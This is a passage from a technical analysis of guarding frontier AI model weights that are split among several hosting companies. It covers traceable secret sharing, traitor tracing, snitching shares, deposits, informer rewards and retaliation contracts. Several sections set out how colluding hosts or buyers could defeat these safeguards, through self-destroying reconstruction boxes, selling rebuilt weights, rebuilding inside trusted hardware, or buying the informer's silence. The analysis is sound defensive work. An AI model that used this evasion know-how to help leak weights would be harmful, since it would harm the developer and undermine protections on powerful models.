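But hosts would have less reason than the students to betray each other. A student who cut the price earned 296 points instead of 180, and reporting the cartel at the same time removed the risk of a fine. Hosts that have already been paid for their shares have no price to undercut, and they gain nothing from reporting except protection in case someone else reports first or the developer finds out. If each host expects the others to stay silent, immunity alone may not lead anyone to come forward.

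A report also led automatically to a fine in the experiment. The computer had a record of which students had formed a cartel, so nobody could deny it or make a false accusation. A host that reports a leak, however, has to convince a judge, and its former partners can claim that it invented the evidence. If only one report in ten convinced the judge, the penalty would deter each partner only if the chance of a report was above 57 percent.

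Hosts can also choose whom they collude with, while the students were paired at random. In the companion study, *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), leniency deterred cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Prices in the later experiment fit this pattern. Pairs that formed a cartel despite leniency and the 1,000-point fine charged an average of 7.9 without outside detection, compared with 4.9 in the game without fines. Distrust would probably stop leaks sooner among hosts that know little about each other than among hosts with common owners or a long history of working together.

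*Trust, Salience and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the total a student had already paid in fines strongly deterred further cartels, possibly because past fines came easily to mind. Hosts would decide without that experience, so the deterrent effect might be weaker for them than for students whose partners had turned them in.

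## Cryptographic methods for tracing shares offered for sale

In the cartel experiment, the computer always knew which students had formed a cartel, but a developer that obtains leaked shares has to work out who sold them and then convince a judge. Cryptographers have designed secret-sharing schemes that help with both tasks, though only for some kinds of sale.

In 2021, Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan considered a buyer who offers each host money for its share and a way to hand it over that hides who sold. If the method works, a host can sell without fear of a penalty. They proposed traceable secret sharing to address this problem. Hoffmann's *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* describes the aim as letting anyone who obtains the leaked information identify at least one seller and prove that seller's guilt.

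### How sellers disguise a share

A developer can trace an ordinary Shamir share to its holder. In the earlier example with a threshold of two, the developer hid the weight 42 in the line 42 + 15x, modulo 101, and gave hosts 1, 2 and 3 the values 57, 72 and 87. If the developer finds the value 57 at position 1 for sale, it can use its records to identify the share as host 1's.

That does not prove host 1 sold it, because hosts 2 and 3 can compute the line from their own shares, read off 57 and sell that instead. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, warn that t colluders can frame innocent parties this way.

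Colluders can also sell values that no host ever held. For example, the line has heights 91 and 39 at positions 10 and 20, and a buyer who has both can recover the secret, 42.

The sellers can even avoid showing the buyer a point on the line. Hosts 1 and 2 can recover the weight by calculating 2 × 57 − 72. Suppose they agree on the random number 30. Host 1 submits 2 × 57 + 30 and host 2 submits −72 − 30, which are 43 and 100 modulo 101. The buyer adds them modulo 101 and gets the weight, 42. Any other pair of hosts could have submitted the same two numbers by agreeing on a different random number, so the submissions don't show who sold.

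In the 2021 model, as Boneh and colleagues summarise it, each seller applies a function to its share and gives the buyer the result. The tracer receives the results, a description of the functions and the program that the buyer uses to combine the results. This model covers sales by t or more hosts, but the developer has to capture what each seller handed over, which the buyer can delete after rebuilding the weights.

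### Questioning a reconstruction box

Traceable secret sharing, as described in a separate 2024 paper by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, requires less evidence. In their model, f hosts, fewer than the threshold t, build a reconstruction box. This is a program or device that contains their shares and returns the secret when someone supplies t − f more. Because the sellers may scramble the program so that nobody can read the shares inside, the tracer can only feed it inputs and study its outputs. In the running example of five hosts with a threshold of three, two hosts could sell such a box to a buyer who already has a third share.

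In the tracing method based on Shamir's scheme, the developer gives each host a random position, which the host keeps secret, and the height of the curve there. These random positions replace the public positions 1, 2 and 3. The developer also applies a one-way function F, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to every position. The tracer holds only the results, listed by host.

Suppose that one host in the threshold-of-two example has position 7, where the line has height 46, and sells a box containing this share. Tracing then takes four steps:

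1. The tracer makes up a share at position 8 with height 0 and feeds it to the box. The box draws a line through this point and the leaked one and returns the height where the line crosses the vertical axis, which is 65.
2. The tracer repeats the query with height 1 instead of 0. The box returns 58.
3. The answer changed by d = 58 − 65 = −7. For a made-up share at position x, the leaked position is xd/(d − 1), which here is 8 × (−7)/(−8) = 7.
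4. The tracer computes F(7) and finds the host whose entry on the list matches.

The box can't tell the made-up shares from real ones, because the single share inside it is compatible with any height at position 8. Neither answer is the true weight, 42, so the tracer can identify the seller without learning it. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (Qiao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a related requirement called tracer secrecy, under which fewer than t hosts learn nothing about the secret even if they also have the tracing key.

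With two sellers at positions a and b and a threshold of three, the change d depends on the tracer's position x:

1/d(x) = (1 − x/a)(1 − x/b).

This is a quadratic in x that equals 1 at x = 0 and 0 at the two leaked positions. Measuring d at two positions, with two queries each, determines the quadratic, and its zeros identify both sellers.

Real boxes may fail on some inputs. Qiao and colleagues define a good box as one that rebuilds the secret with at least a set probability when it receives randomly chosen shares from outside the coalition. Sellers can slow tracing by making the box less reliable, but this also makes it less useful to the buyer. Hoffmann's own scheme, which uses remainders instead of curves, takes on average 100 times as long to trace a box that works once in 100 attempts as one that always works.

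### What the judge sees

In the example, the tracer gives the judge the number 7. The judge computes F(7) and checks it against the entry for the accused host. Since the tracer began with only F(7), and F is hard to reverse, the 7 must have come from somewhere else, such as the box. With only 100 possible positions, anyone could find the 7 by trying them all, so a real scheme needs far more.

Cryptographers call protection against false accusations non-imputability. In the test Hoffmann describes, an attacker knows the secret, every other host's share, and both the tracing and verification keys. The scheme passes if the attacker still has a negligible chance of producing a proof against the remaining host. If Hoffmann's scheme is set so that tracing takes roughly a trillion steps per leaked share, a forger has about one chance in a trillion trillion of succeeding. Forged proofs would therefore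 add almost nothing to q, the chance that an innocent host pays.

This protection does not extend to the dealer, who chose the positions and can reveal any of them. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues explain in *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2025) that the 2024 scheme assumes a trusted dealer separate from the tracer. A developer that both deals the shares and accuses the hosts would not meet that condition, so an outside party would have to deal them. The 2021 scheme avoids the problem by including in each share a part that only the host knows, but its shares grow with the square of the secret's size, which is why Hoffmann calls it impractical.

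The table compares the space each host would need for a trillion weights, at 64 bits per number, with the space it would need for a 256-bit key that unlocks an encrypted copy of the model. The figure for the 2021 scheme is for splitting each weight separately and leaves out constant factors.

| Scheme | Size of a share relative to the secret | Trillion-weight model | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
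| Shamir | Equal | 8 terabytes | 32 bytes |
| 2021 | Grows with the square | About 512 terabytes | About 8 kilobytes |
| 2024 | Twice | 16 terabytes | 64 bytes |
| Baghery and colleagues | Two or three times | 16 or 24 terabytes | 64 or 96 bytes |

Even the 2021 scheme needs little space for a key, but the later schemes are much more practical for whole models. A well-funded attacker might be able to search 64-bit positions, though, and using longer numbers would increase these figures. Secret positions also complicate running a model on shares, because the usual ways of multiplying Shamir shares use the hosts' positions.

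Baghery and colleagues keep the positions public and have each host add a random number of its own to the share it gets from the developer. Each host then publishes a commitment that fixes this number without revealing it. They argue that nobody would buy a share without the host's number, because the system where the buyer wants to use the share would require proof of both parts. This argument makes sense for a password or a decryption service. The scheme probably wouldn't protect model weights, since a buyer can rebuild the weights from the developer's part alone and run them on its own machines, which don't require proof.

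### Boxes that defeat tracing

Baghery and colleagues object that sellers could design a box to destroy itself after one query. In the example, the tracer would then have only the answer 65, and for almost every possible position there is a height that would produce it. The developer can copy the box and query each copy once if it is an ordinary program, but not if the sellers run it on their own server or lock it inside tamper-resistant hardware. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for tracing boxes that remember earlier queries.

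Hoffmann points out that if the sellers had the list of F values, the box could also check whether a share is real by applying F to each input and rejecting positions that belong to no host. The tracing key therefore has to stay private. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tracer's private key with cooperation among a threshold number of hosts. In the running example, if two hosts sell, the three innocent ones are just enough to meet that threshold.

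Some schemes publish records that let hosts check whether the dealer gave them valid shares. A box can also use these records to reject made-up shares, which don't appear in them. In *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025), the dealer adds dummy shares to the records before anyone can build a box, so that the tracer can use them later. The prototype took between 0.23 and 78 seconds to trace a box among 32 to 256 parties, so speed should not be a problem for a panel of five when the secret is a short key. The guarantee assumes that the box always works.

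In *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (2025, published at EUROCRYPT 2026), Goyal, Jain and Partap make a broader criticism, showing that sellers can easily build boxes for which all the earlier tracing guarantees fail. Their stronger definitions cover boxes that do much less. As Farràs and Guiot explain, each box carries a label listing the hosts whose shares it needs, and when it receives those shares it only has to distinguish between two possible secrets, not return the secret.

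The 2024 guarantee applies to boxes that return the exact secret, but an approximate copy of model weights can be worth buying. The leaked Miqu model, for example, was a compressed version of the original. If the box in the example rounds its answers to the nearest ten, it returns 70 and 60 instead of 65 and 58, and the tracer's formula gives position 44 instead of 7. A better calculation might still find the seller.

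Under the new definitions, Goyal and colleagues can trace a box that needs shares only from hosts that did not help build it. They prove that no scheme can guarantee tracing if the box also needs shares from some of the hosts that built it.

They offer two constructions, which work for a wide range of rules about who may rebuild the secret. One relies only on one-way functions. The other also needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart two that behave identically. Known versions are far too slow for practical use. Farràs and Guiot have since designed a scheme that is secure without unproven assumptions, for the case where the two groups of hosts don't overlap. It is still unclear how much storage and computing time a trillion weights would require.

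Rules other than "any three of five" could help a developer ensure that every qualifying group includes a host with a lot to lose. An earlier paper, *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025), extended tracing to such rules. In its model, the hosts don't know which groups qualify, so sellers would find it harder to promise a buyer a working set.

### When t hosts sell together

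The reconstruction-box schemes assume that fewer than t hosts collude. Qiao and colleagues explain that t or more hosts can rebuild the secret and leak it "without leaving a meaningful tracing target". Their schemes share quantum states, but the same problem arises when the secret consists of ordinary numbers. Any t hosts rebuild the same file, so a tracer who has only that file cannot tell which hosts leaked it.

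Boneh and colleagues can trace t or more colluders in a related setting called threshold decryption. The developer encrypts data and gives each host a share of the decryption key. Each host uses its share to partially decrypt the data, and any t of these partial decryptions together reveal the data without anyone assembling the key. Colluding hosts could sell a decoder, a program that decrypts anything encrypted for the group. In an ordinary threshold decryption system, they can build the decoder around a master key that doesn't identify any of them.

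Threshold traitor tracing lets the developer trace such a decoder by testing it on specially altered files. In a simplified version, each file excludes some hosts, meaning their keys can't decrypt it. Suppose hosts 2, 3 and 4 have sold a decoder and the threshold is three. The decoder works on a file that excludes only host 1, because all three of its keys are still usable. It fails on a file that excludes hosts 1 and 2, because only two of its keys are usable. The developer can therefore tell that the decoder contains host 2's key.

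A decoder built from exactly t keys stops working as soon as the developer excludes one of them, so the developer cannot identify the others with further tests of this kind. *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) reports that many schemes find only one colluder. It proves that with existing techniques, finding nearly all t colluders requires encrypted files whose size grows at least in proportion to t. It also gives a scheme that finds t colluders using files whose size grows with the square of t. With a threshold of three, either rate of growth is probably manageable. *Optimal Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2025) keeps keys and encrypted files small even for very large groups, but that would matter little for a panel of five.

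*Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited* (Bormet, Faust and Othman, 2026) shows that the usual techniques are also vulnerable when the buyer is itself a host, and proposes identifying several colluders as a remedy. A rival developer that hosts shares, as Alphabet might, would be this kind of buyer.

Boneh and colleagues designed their method for blockchain transactions, votes and sealed-bid auctions, so applying it to model weights is an inference. In those settings new encrypted messages keep arriving, and a buyer needs a decoder to read them. A model is one large file, so three hosts can decrypt it once and sell the result instead of a decoder. Regular releases of new models would not force them to sell a decoder either, since they could decrypt each release as it appeared.

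The hosts could also keep the decoder and decrypt files for buyers anonymously. Boneh and colleagues acknowledge that such a service would defeat their tracing, because the hosts could shut it down at the first suspicious file, but they expect some buyers to refuse to use it, since the hosts would see the data first and could exploit it. Someone buying a bid in an auction has good reason to worry about that, but a buyer of weights has less, because the model still works after the hosts have seen it. The hosts might still sell the weights to someone else as well.

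### The effect on the penalty probability

The developer can start tracing only after obtaining the box or decoder. Boneh and colleagues assume that a whistleblower reveals what the buyer purchased. Tracing can therefore make the developer more likely to identify the leaker and prove who it was, but not more likely to notice a leak or collect the penalty.

In the running example, the chances of noticing and collection are 0.2 and 0.5. The table is based on these values and on the assumption that a successful trace makes both attribution and proof certain. If a scheme finds only one of three sellers, and all three are equally likely to be found, each has a one-third chance of attribution. The gain is again $1 billion per host.

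| What the hosts sell | p for each seller | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction box, all sellers traced | 10% | $10 billion |
| Decoder, all three sellers traced | 10% | $10 billion |
| Decoder, one of three sellers traced | 3.3% | $30 billion |
| Plain weights | 0.5% | $200 billion |

A penalty could deter a host the size of Fireworks only if p is above 5.7 percent, so it could work at 10 percent but not at 3.3 percent. If the chance of noticing a privately sold box were 0.02 instead of 0.2, p would be only 1 percent even with perfect tracing, and deterrence would require a $100 billion penalty.

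In practice, tracing is unlikely to prove with certainty that a host leaked its share deliberately. It shows whose share is in the box, but the host can still blame an intruder. The hosting contract could make each host liable for its share however it escaped, which would make proof easier but would also penalise hosts whose shares were stolen.

A developer could improve its chance of noticing a sale by posing as a buyer. If it received a box or an unaltered share, tracing could identify the seller even if the sale was anonymous. If attribution and proof were certain and the probability of collection were 0.5, p would exceed 5.7 percent as long as the developer made at least one in eight of the offers that hosts accepted. But if three hosts anonymously sold it the plain weights, the developer would know about the leak without knowing which hosts to penalise.

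Hosts that understand this will sell plain weights, so in the example the developer still needs a $200 billion penalty wherever three hosts are willing to cooperate. Tracing does make it riskier for a host to sell its share separately, because the host has to trust that the buyer is real and will delete the share. Hosts that rebuild the weights before selling avoid that risk, but they first have to find willing partners, who may then be able to expose them.

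## Rewards and proofs for hosts that report collusion

Hosts that rebuild the weights before selling them leave the developer nothing to trace, but each of them knows what the others did. Suppose three hosts leak a model and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. All three stay silent with a probability of 0.95³, or 85.7 percent, so the leak comes to light 14.3 percent of the time. If every seller then pays, a penalty of about $7 billion per host cancels a gain of $1 billion, compared with $200 billion in the running example. Larger groups are more likely to be exposed:

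| Chance that each colluder reports | Exposure, three colluders | Break-even penalty | Exposure, twenty colluders | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | $34 billion | 18% | $5.5 billion |
| 5% | 14.3% | $7.0 billion | 64% | $1.6 billion |
| 10% | 27% | $3.7 billion | 88% | $1.1 billion |

These figures assume that a host that reports the collusion also pays the penalty. A developer that wants reports would have to exempt that host, and a host that stays silent would then pay only if one of its partners reports. If three hosts collude and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting, a silent host pays 9.75 percent of the time, and the break-even penalty is $10.3 billion.

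The hosts probably won't decide independently, though. They can choose partners they trust, and whatever prompts one to talk, such as an investigation into all three, may prompt the others too. If they always talk or stay silent together, the chance of exposure is only 5 percent and the penalty rises to $20 billion.

Each host's choice also depends on what it expects the others to do, as the students' choices did in the leniency experiment with no outside detection. A report may therefore be very unlikely in groups that expect silence and almost certain in groups that expect a report.

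Colluders can also limit who is able to report. Dziembowski and colleagues describe a group that sends all its data to one leader, so that only the leader has evidence. If the three hosts choose their most loyal member as leader, and that member has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting, the break-even penalty goes back to $200 billion.

### Shares that create evidence

A report of collusion is of little use if the other hosts can claim that the reporter invented it. Dziembowski and colleagues propose a scheme called secret sharing with snitching, which is designed so that colluders cannot recover the secret without giving at least one of them proof of the collusion. A blockchain program called the judge holds the hosts' deposits for longer than the secret has to stay hidden. Because all the judge's records are public, hosts with reputations to protect could do without the blockchain and have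 reporters publish their proofs for anyone to check.

The developer could more simply sign every share, so that a host holding a partner's signed share could use it as proof that the partner had sent it. This scheme has three weaknesses. The partner could remove the signature before sending the share. The developer could frame an innocent host with another host's help. Hosts that rebuilt the secret inside MPC would never see one another's shares.

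Dziembowski and colleagues solve these problems with a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking output. The only known way to find an input that gives a particular output is to try one candidate after another. When the secret needs all the hosts, the scheme works as follows:

1. Each host picks a long random number and keeps it secret. The developer picks a much shorter one.
2. The hosts and the developer use MPC to combine the hosts' numbers, attach the developer's number and hash the result. Nobody sees the combined number, but the judge records the hash.
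3. The developer repeats this many times, encrypts the secret with a key derived from its short numbers, and gives every host the encrypted copy.
4. To recover the secret, the hosts combine their long numbers, and one of them tries every possible short number until the hashes match the judge's records.

Whoever finds a match has an input that produces the judge's hash. This input is the proof, and the judge can check it with a single hash computation.

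Colluders would avoid creating this proof if they could search inside MPC. The scheme assumes that they can't, because common hash functions lack the algebraic structure that makes some calculations fast in MPC. Computing the few hashes needed for the set-up is feasible, but a massive search is not. Suppose colluders could compute about a trillion hashes (2⁴⁰) inside MPC, and the developer repeats the set-up 128 times. By the scheme's formulas, each short number then has 37 bits. The set-up takes 128 hashes inside MPC, while recovering the secret takes 8.8 trillion on average. One machine computing a billion hashes a second outside MPC would need about two and a half hours, but the colluders could compute only an eighth of the required hashes inside MPC.

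Dziembowski and colleagues prove two guarantees under this assumption. Punishability means that some colluder can produce a valid proof at least about as often as the group learns anything about the secret. If colluders reconstruct the secret one time in ten, one of them can produce a proof about one time in ten. Unframability means that even the developer and all the other hosts together can't produce a proof against a host that kept its number to itself. The developer can therefore deal the shares itself, whereas the 2024 version of traceable secret sharing needs an outside dealer.

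When the threshold t is less than the number of hosts n, the scheme gives each pair of hosts its own search problem and splits the secret so that every colluder must solve problems with at least t − 1 others. A reporter's proof therefore identifies the other host in the pair. With five hosts and 128 repetitions, set-up requires computing 3,200 hashes inside MPC.

The scheme must exclude any single party that controls t shares, and it also needs a clear rule about when recovery is illegal. Dziembowski and colleagues designed it for secrets that later become public, such as sealed bids, votes and documents under embargo. Once the hosts have opened such a secret legitimately, a proof no longer shows collusion. Developers don't plan to publish frontier weights, so the deposits would have to stay locked for as long as the model was worth stealing.

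Colluders would also have much longer to search than in an auction that closes in an hour. A trillion hashes over two years is only about 17,000 a second. Hosts with enough equipment to run a large model under MPC might manage more, and the developer would have to lengthen the search in proportion. A search with a thousand times as many hashes would still be practical, because a thousand ordinary machines could share the legitimate search and finish it in two and a half hours.

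### Why it protects a stored key but not a running model

Hosts that serve a model under MPC must constantly compute on its weights, which they can't do with snitching shares. One host could recover the weights and run the model alone, but secret sharing is meant to keep any host from having a usable copy. The hosts could try to recover the weights inside MPC, but the scheme is designed to make that infeasible. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) notes the same property in cryptocurrency wallets: hosts with snitching shares of a key can't use it to sign a transaction inside MPC unless one of them first learns the key. If the developer also gave its hosts ordinary shares for running the model, the hosts could pool those to recover the weights without leaving proof.

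The scheme could still protect a backup copy of the model. A developer could encrypt the copy and split the key with snitching shares, on the understanding that nobody opens it unless the developer loses the original. If that happened, the hosts could send their numbers to the developer, which would do the search itself so that no host saw the key. The judge would have to release the deposits first, because the search would give the developer the same evidence a colluder would have.

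Kelkar and colleagues also study hosts that hold a key in shares and answer customers' queries with it, which is closer to running a model. The hosts must record every query in a public log. If they answer a query without logging it, the customer can prove this by showing the query and its valid answer. This works for digital signatures, because anyone can check whether a signature is genuine.

This scheme would probably not work for a language model. Kelkar and colleagues prove that customers can't have proof that an answer went unlogged if the log reveals nothing about the queries, because a customer could then pass off a logged answer as an unlogged one. MPC is meant to hide users' prompts in this way. They also point out that if an answer needs a separate certificate of authenticity, colluding hosts can leave it out. A language model's answers would need such a certificate, because text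 has no built-in check that a particular model wrote it. And once a buyer has a full copy of the weights, it no longer needs to send the hosts any queries.

### An earlier scheme for private database searches

Gong and colleagues had already tried paying colluders to betray one another in private information retrieval. To get a database entry without revealing which one, a user sends differently disguised queries to several servers that hold identical copies of the database. The servers can identify the entry only by comparing their queries.

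A guessing game illustrates the idea. A host splits a secret bit among k players, who need all k shares to recover it. The first player to guess correctly wins $2, and each of the others loses $4. A wrong guess costs the guesser $4. A player who guesses blindly loses $1 on average, so nobody should. If k is 3 and the players pool their shares, they all know the answer and race to give it. Each has a one in three chance of winning $2 and a two in three chance of losing $4, for an average loss of $2. Every player therefore expects to lose money by pooling shares, even though nobody outside the game can see them do it.

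In the real mechanism, servers earn a fee for each answer. The first to report collusion can receive a reward, while its accomplices lose their fees and pay a penalty. When the service runs once, or a known number of times, the mechanism needs no reward. It works if

fee + (k − 1)/k × penalty > value of the secret.

The fraction appears because one of the k servers reports first and escapes the penalty. With three servers, a secret worth $1 billion to each, and a fee of $100 million, the penalty would have to exceed $1.35 billion.

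The scheme must also prevent false accusations, since a server may be able to guess what the user wants without colluding. Each user therefore sends a real query and a random one, in shuffled order, and posts a sealed record of both on a public board. To accuse the others, a server states what the group calculated and the result. The accused servers must unseal their records so that a program can repeat the calculation, and they lose the case if they refuse. A server that makes a false accusation pays a fine.

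Collusion is harder to prevent when the service runs indefinitely, because servers may settle into always colluding and never reporting. Gong and colleagues' scheme then needs positive rewards and many more servers than any one query uses, so that the same servers rarely work together and no server handles much valuable information. The scheme is meant for blockchains, which can have thousands of suitable machines. A model's hosts are in almost the opposite position, because the same five companies hold shares of the same valuable secret for the whole contract.

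### Contracts that punish informers

Colluders who know about a reward for reporting can prepare for it. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion, after the smart contracts (programs that hold and pay out money on a blockchain) that colluders could use. Before leaking, the hosts put money into a contract that destroys all of it if anyone reports them. Any report triggers this, so even an anonymous informer loses their deposit. According to Kelkar and colleagues, an earlier paper on rewards for secret sharing did not consider such contracts, and another considered only one form of retaliation.

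Suppose the contract covers three hosts that must all take part in a leak and would each gain $1 billion from it. The developer asks each for a deposit slightly above $1 billion. If exactly one report arrives, the judge takes all three deposits and pays the reporter slightly more than the reporter lost. If two or more arrive, the judge takes the deposits and pays nothing, because reports are anonymous and one host could otherwise file several. Without a retaliation contract, the hosts can't all stay silent, since each would do slightly better by reporting. The hosts that don't report lose slightly more than they gained. At least one host can foresee this, so it refuses to join.

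A retaliation contract can defeat this or any other such mechanism. If each of n hosts deposits D, a reporter can receive at most nD, including its own deposit, so it gains at most (n − 1)D. A contract that threatens to destroy that much of the reporter's money removes the incentive to report. Kelkar and colleagues prove that this holds even when the proof identifies every colluder.

The developer could add its own money to the reward, but the colluders could answer with a larger threat. A reward larger than all the deposits combined would also give honest hosts a reason to collude just to report it and share the profit. Kelkar and colleagues rule out such rewards by requiring the deposits to cover every payment.

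### How much the colluders must stake

No deposit is safe against every retaliation contract, but a moderate one can force colluders to stake a great deal. Suppose the three hosts each deposit $6 billion, and a sole reporter receives all $18 billion. Even after losing its own $6 billion deposit and $10 billion it had put into the retaliation contract, the reporter would still be $2 billion better off than if it had stayed silent. The other two hosts each gained $1 billion from the leak and lost $6 billion. If the contract divides the reporter's $10 billion between them, they only break even, and a tiny addition to the developer's deposits would leave them with a loss. One of the hosts will therefore refuse to join.

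If the stake is above $10 billion, the colluders can report themselves. One of them collects the $18 billion, and the contract forces it to pass on enough to cover its partners' losses. The group gets all three deposits back and also keeps the proceeds of the leak.

In general, if each colluder gains V, a deposit D withstands retaliation deposits up to

(t − 1)(D − V).

When D is many times larger than V, this is close to (t − 1)D, the rougher figure that Kelkar and colleagues give in their summary. They prove that no mechanism with the same deposit can do better if only one colluder holds the proof. For several proof-holders, their result covers only some kinds of mechanism. With a gain of $1 billion per host, the limits are:

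| Deposit per host | Retaliation deposit withstood, t = 3 | Retaliation deposit withstood, t = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | None | None |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | $19 billion |
| $6 billion | $10 billion | $95 billion |
| $10 billion | $18 billion | $171 billion |

If a buyer had only $3 billion to divide among twenty hosts, each host would gain $150 million, and a $2 billion deposit would withstand $35 billion instead of $19 billion. A larger threshold therefore helps the developer in two ways, although few developers could find twenty independent hosts.

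The formula doesn't include the chance of outside detection, so a deposit of a few billion dollars could be enough in the running example, which otherwise needs a $200 billion penalty because the developer so rarely catches anyone. This assumes that the colluders can't avoid creating a proof and can't afford a larger threat.

Being judgment-proof limits the colluders' threats as well as the developer's penalties. If a host is worth W, whatever it deposits with the developer is no longer available for retaliation. The remaining W − D is too small to defeat the mechanism when D is at least

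(W + (t − 1)V)/t.

For hosts worth $17.5 billion, like Fireworks, this gives $6.5 billion when t is 3 and $1.8 billion when t is 20. Few companies of that size could put $6.5 billion in escrow, but a shortage of cash would also limit the retaliation deposit. If each of three hosts could raise only $1.5 billion, a deposit of about $1.17 billion would leave them too little to threaten one another effectively. Kelkar and colleagues doubt that hosts could borrow the rest, because the lender would bear the loss if someone reported.

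Colluders also have to keep their money locked up for as long as a report would earn a reward. If money in escrow earns nothing and could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, a $10 billion retaliation deposit costs a host $1 billion a year, which wipes out the host's gain from the leak after one year. Kelkar and colleagues use a similar argument for customers who deal only briefly with a long-lived service. A customer who knows about collusion can wait until the hosts return its retaliation deposit and then report them. To prevent this, the hosts would have to keep the deposit forever, which few customers would accept.

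The developer's deposits are expensive for the same reason. On the same assumptions, five deposits of $6 billion each would cost honest hosts $3 billion a year, as much as the buyer is offering for the model. Both costs would fall if the escrow accounts paid interest.

### When three of five hosts collude

Kelkar and colleagues find that the limit of (t − 1)(D − V) also holds when any t of n hosts can recover the secret. But their mechanism takes every host's deposit after a report, even from hosts that had no part in the leak. With five deposits of $6 billion and three colluders, the judge confiscates $30 billion, including $6 billion from each of the two honest hosts, and pays the reporter about $18 billion. The other $12 billion could go to the developer, since Kelkar and colleagues propose compensating the victim from the deposits.

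In theory this never happens, because at least one member of every possible trio refuses to join. Real hosts may miscalculate or trust one another more than the theory allows.

Compensation also creates an opportunity for fraud. Kelkar and colleagues argue that a client can't profit by staging a collusion with its hosts, since the hosts' deposits pay for whatever the client receives. That reasoning holds if all the hosts take part. If only three of the five do, the developer and those three could stage a leak that never reaches a buyer and share the two honest hosts' $12 billion.

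Confiscating only the colluders' deposits would solve both problems, and three deposits are enough to pay the $18 billion reward. The proof would then have to identify all three hosts. A proof from snitching shares identifies the reporter's partner in one pair, so a reporter might have to submit several proofs. If the reporter's evidence identified only one partner, the developer could confiscate only that partner's deposit, and the reward would shrink.

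### Gains that nobody knows in advance

The developer has to estimate V before it can set the deposit. If it expects each host to gain $1 billion and sets a deposit of $2 billion, three colluders would each need to stake more than $2 billion in a retaliation contract to defeat the mechanism. If the true gain is $1.5 billion each, they need to stake just over $1 billion each. If the true gain is $2 billion or more each, they need no retaliation contract, because their gains from the leak cover their lost deposits.

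Kelkar and colleagues consider this problem easy for a cryptocurrency wallet, since thieves can't take more than it contains. Where the value is private, they suggest letting the client state how much protection it wants and pay a premium for it, as with insurance. The premium would discourage clients from tying up the hosts' money unnecessarily.

Weights fit neither case well. The developer can say what a leak would cost it, but V depends on what buyers would pay. The gain might rise from $1 billion when the hosts sign to $5 billion after a government bans exports of the model. Kelkar and colleagues give the similar example of a notary service, where a forged signature could be worth almost any amount. They think it may be impossible to build a good mechanism when gains can jump suddenly.

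A developer could ask hosts for a larger deposit whenever its estimate of the gain from a leak rose, but a host already considering a leak might refuse. Basing the deposit on the highest plausible gain, as with penalties, would be safer but would tie up more of the honest hosts' money.

### Collusion inside trusted hardware

All these mechanisms need somebody who can prove the collusion happened. The hosts could avoid giving anyone that proof by sending their shares to a program in an isolated zone of a processor, as in confidential computing. The program would rebuild the weights, encrypt them so that only the buyer could read them, and delete everything else. The hosts could check beforehand that the processor was running the program they had agreed on. No host would see the weights or another host's share.

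Snitching shares might not prevent this. Dziembowski and colleagues build on research on finding calculations that are too slow in both trusted hardware and MPC, but an isolated zone can compute hashes far faster than MPC can. An isolated zone running at close to ordinary speed could finish the search in the earlier example within hours and delete the proof along with the shares. Making the search longer would slow the developer's own recovery of a backup by about as much.

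The colluders would have to trust the hardware more than the developer does. If isolated zones were reliable, the developer could have used one to protect the whole model on a single host's machines, without secret sharing. The host that owns the colluders' machine can physically tamper with it and has a strong motive to do so. With deposits of $6 billion, a host that reports the collusion and faces no retaliation gains $12 billion. Renting the machine from an outsider would only give the outsider the same opportunity to tamper.

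Trusted hardware could also collect the reward for the colluders. Kelkar and colleagues analyse a group that sets up a joint account, which automatically reports the group's own leak and divides the reward. In the simplest mechanism, with three hosts and deposits slightly above $1 billion, each host gains $1 billion from the leak, loses its deposit and receives a third of the reward, so it ends up about $333 million ahead. No host wants to file a second report, because that would cancel the reward, so the group doesn't need a retaliation deposit.

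Raising the deposits to just over $1.5 billion makes this unprofitable. Alternatively, the judge could pay only accounts whose owner can use recent cryptographic methods to prove that one person alone controls the key. Neither remedy helps if the hardware keeps the proof of collusion from everyone and never files a report. The developer then has to find the leak some other way, and p is as low as it was without rewards.

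### Buyers who can outbid the reward

The deposit deters a host only if it is larger than the host's gain, so a rich buyer can overcome it by paying more. With $6 billion deposits, an offer of slightly over $18 billion leaves all three hosts better off even if someone reports them. The developer can't require a deposit larger than a host's assets. For three companies worth $17.5 billion each, about $52.5 billion would be enough to bribe all of them, whatever the deposit, and a government that considered the model vital to its security might pay that.

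The buyer could spend less by paying for silence. If only one host holds the proof, the buyer has to pay that host more than the $12 billion it would gain by reporting, but can pay the others slightly over $1 billion each, for a total of about $14 billion. Paying in yearly instalments would give the host with the proof a reason to stay silent while the payments continued.

With snitching shares, the buyer could also do the search itself. The hosts would send it their numbers, and only the buyer would have the proof. With most buyers, this would make a leak less likely, because a company that paid $3 billion for the weights could keep them, report the hosts anonymously and collect $18 billion. Hosts that foresaw this would refuse to sell unless the buyer put up a large deposit. They would have the same reason to fear that the buyer was the developer in disguise.

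An intelligence agency is a safer customer for the hosts because it would probably value secrecy more than $18 billion, but its employees might not. Anyone at the agency who saw the result of the search could copy the proof, which is only a few numbers long, and claim the reward anonymously.

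## Tests of marked weights, changing shares and monitored transfers

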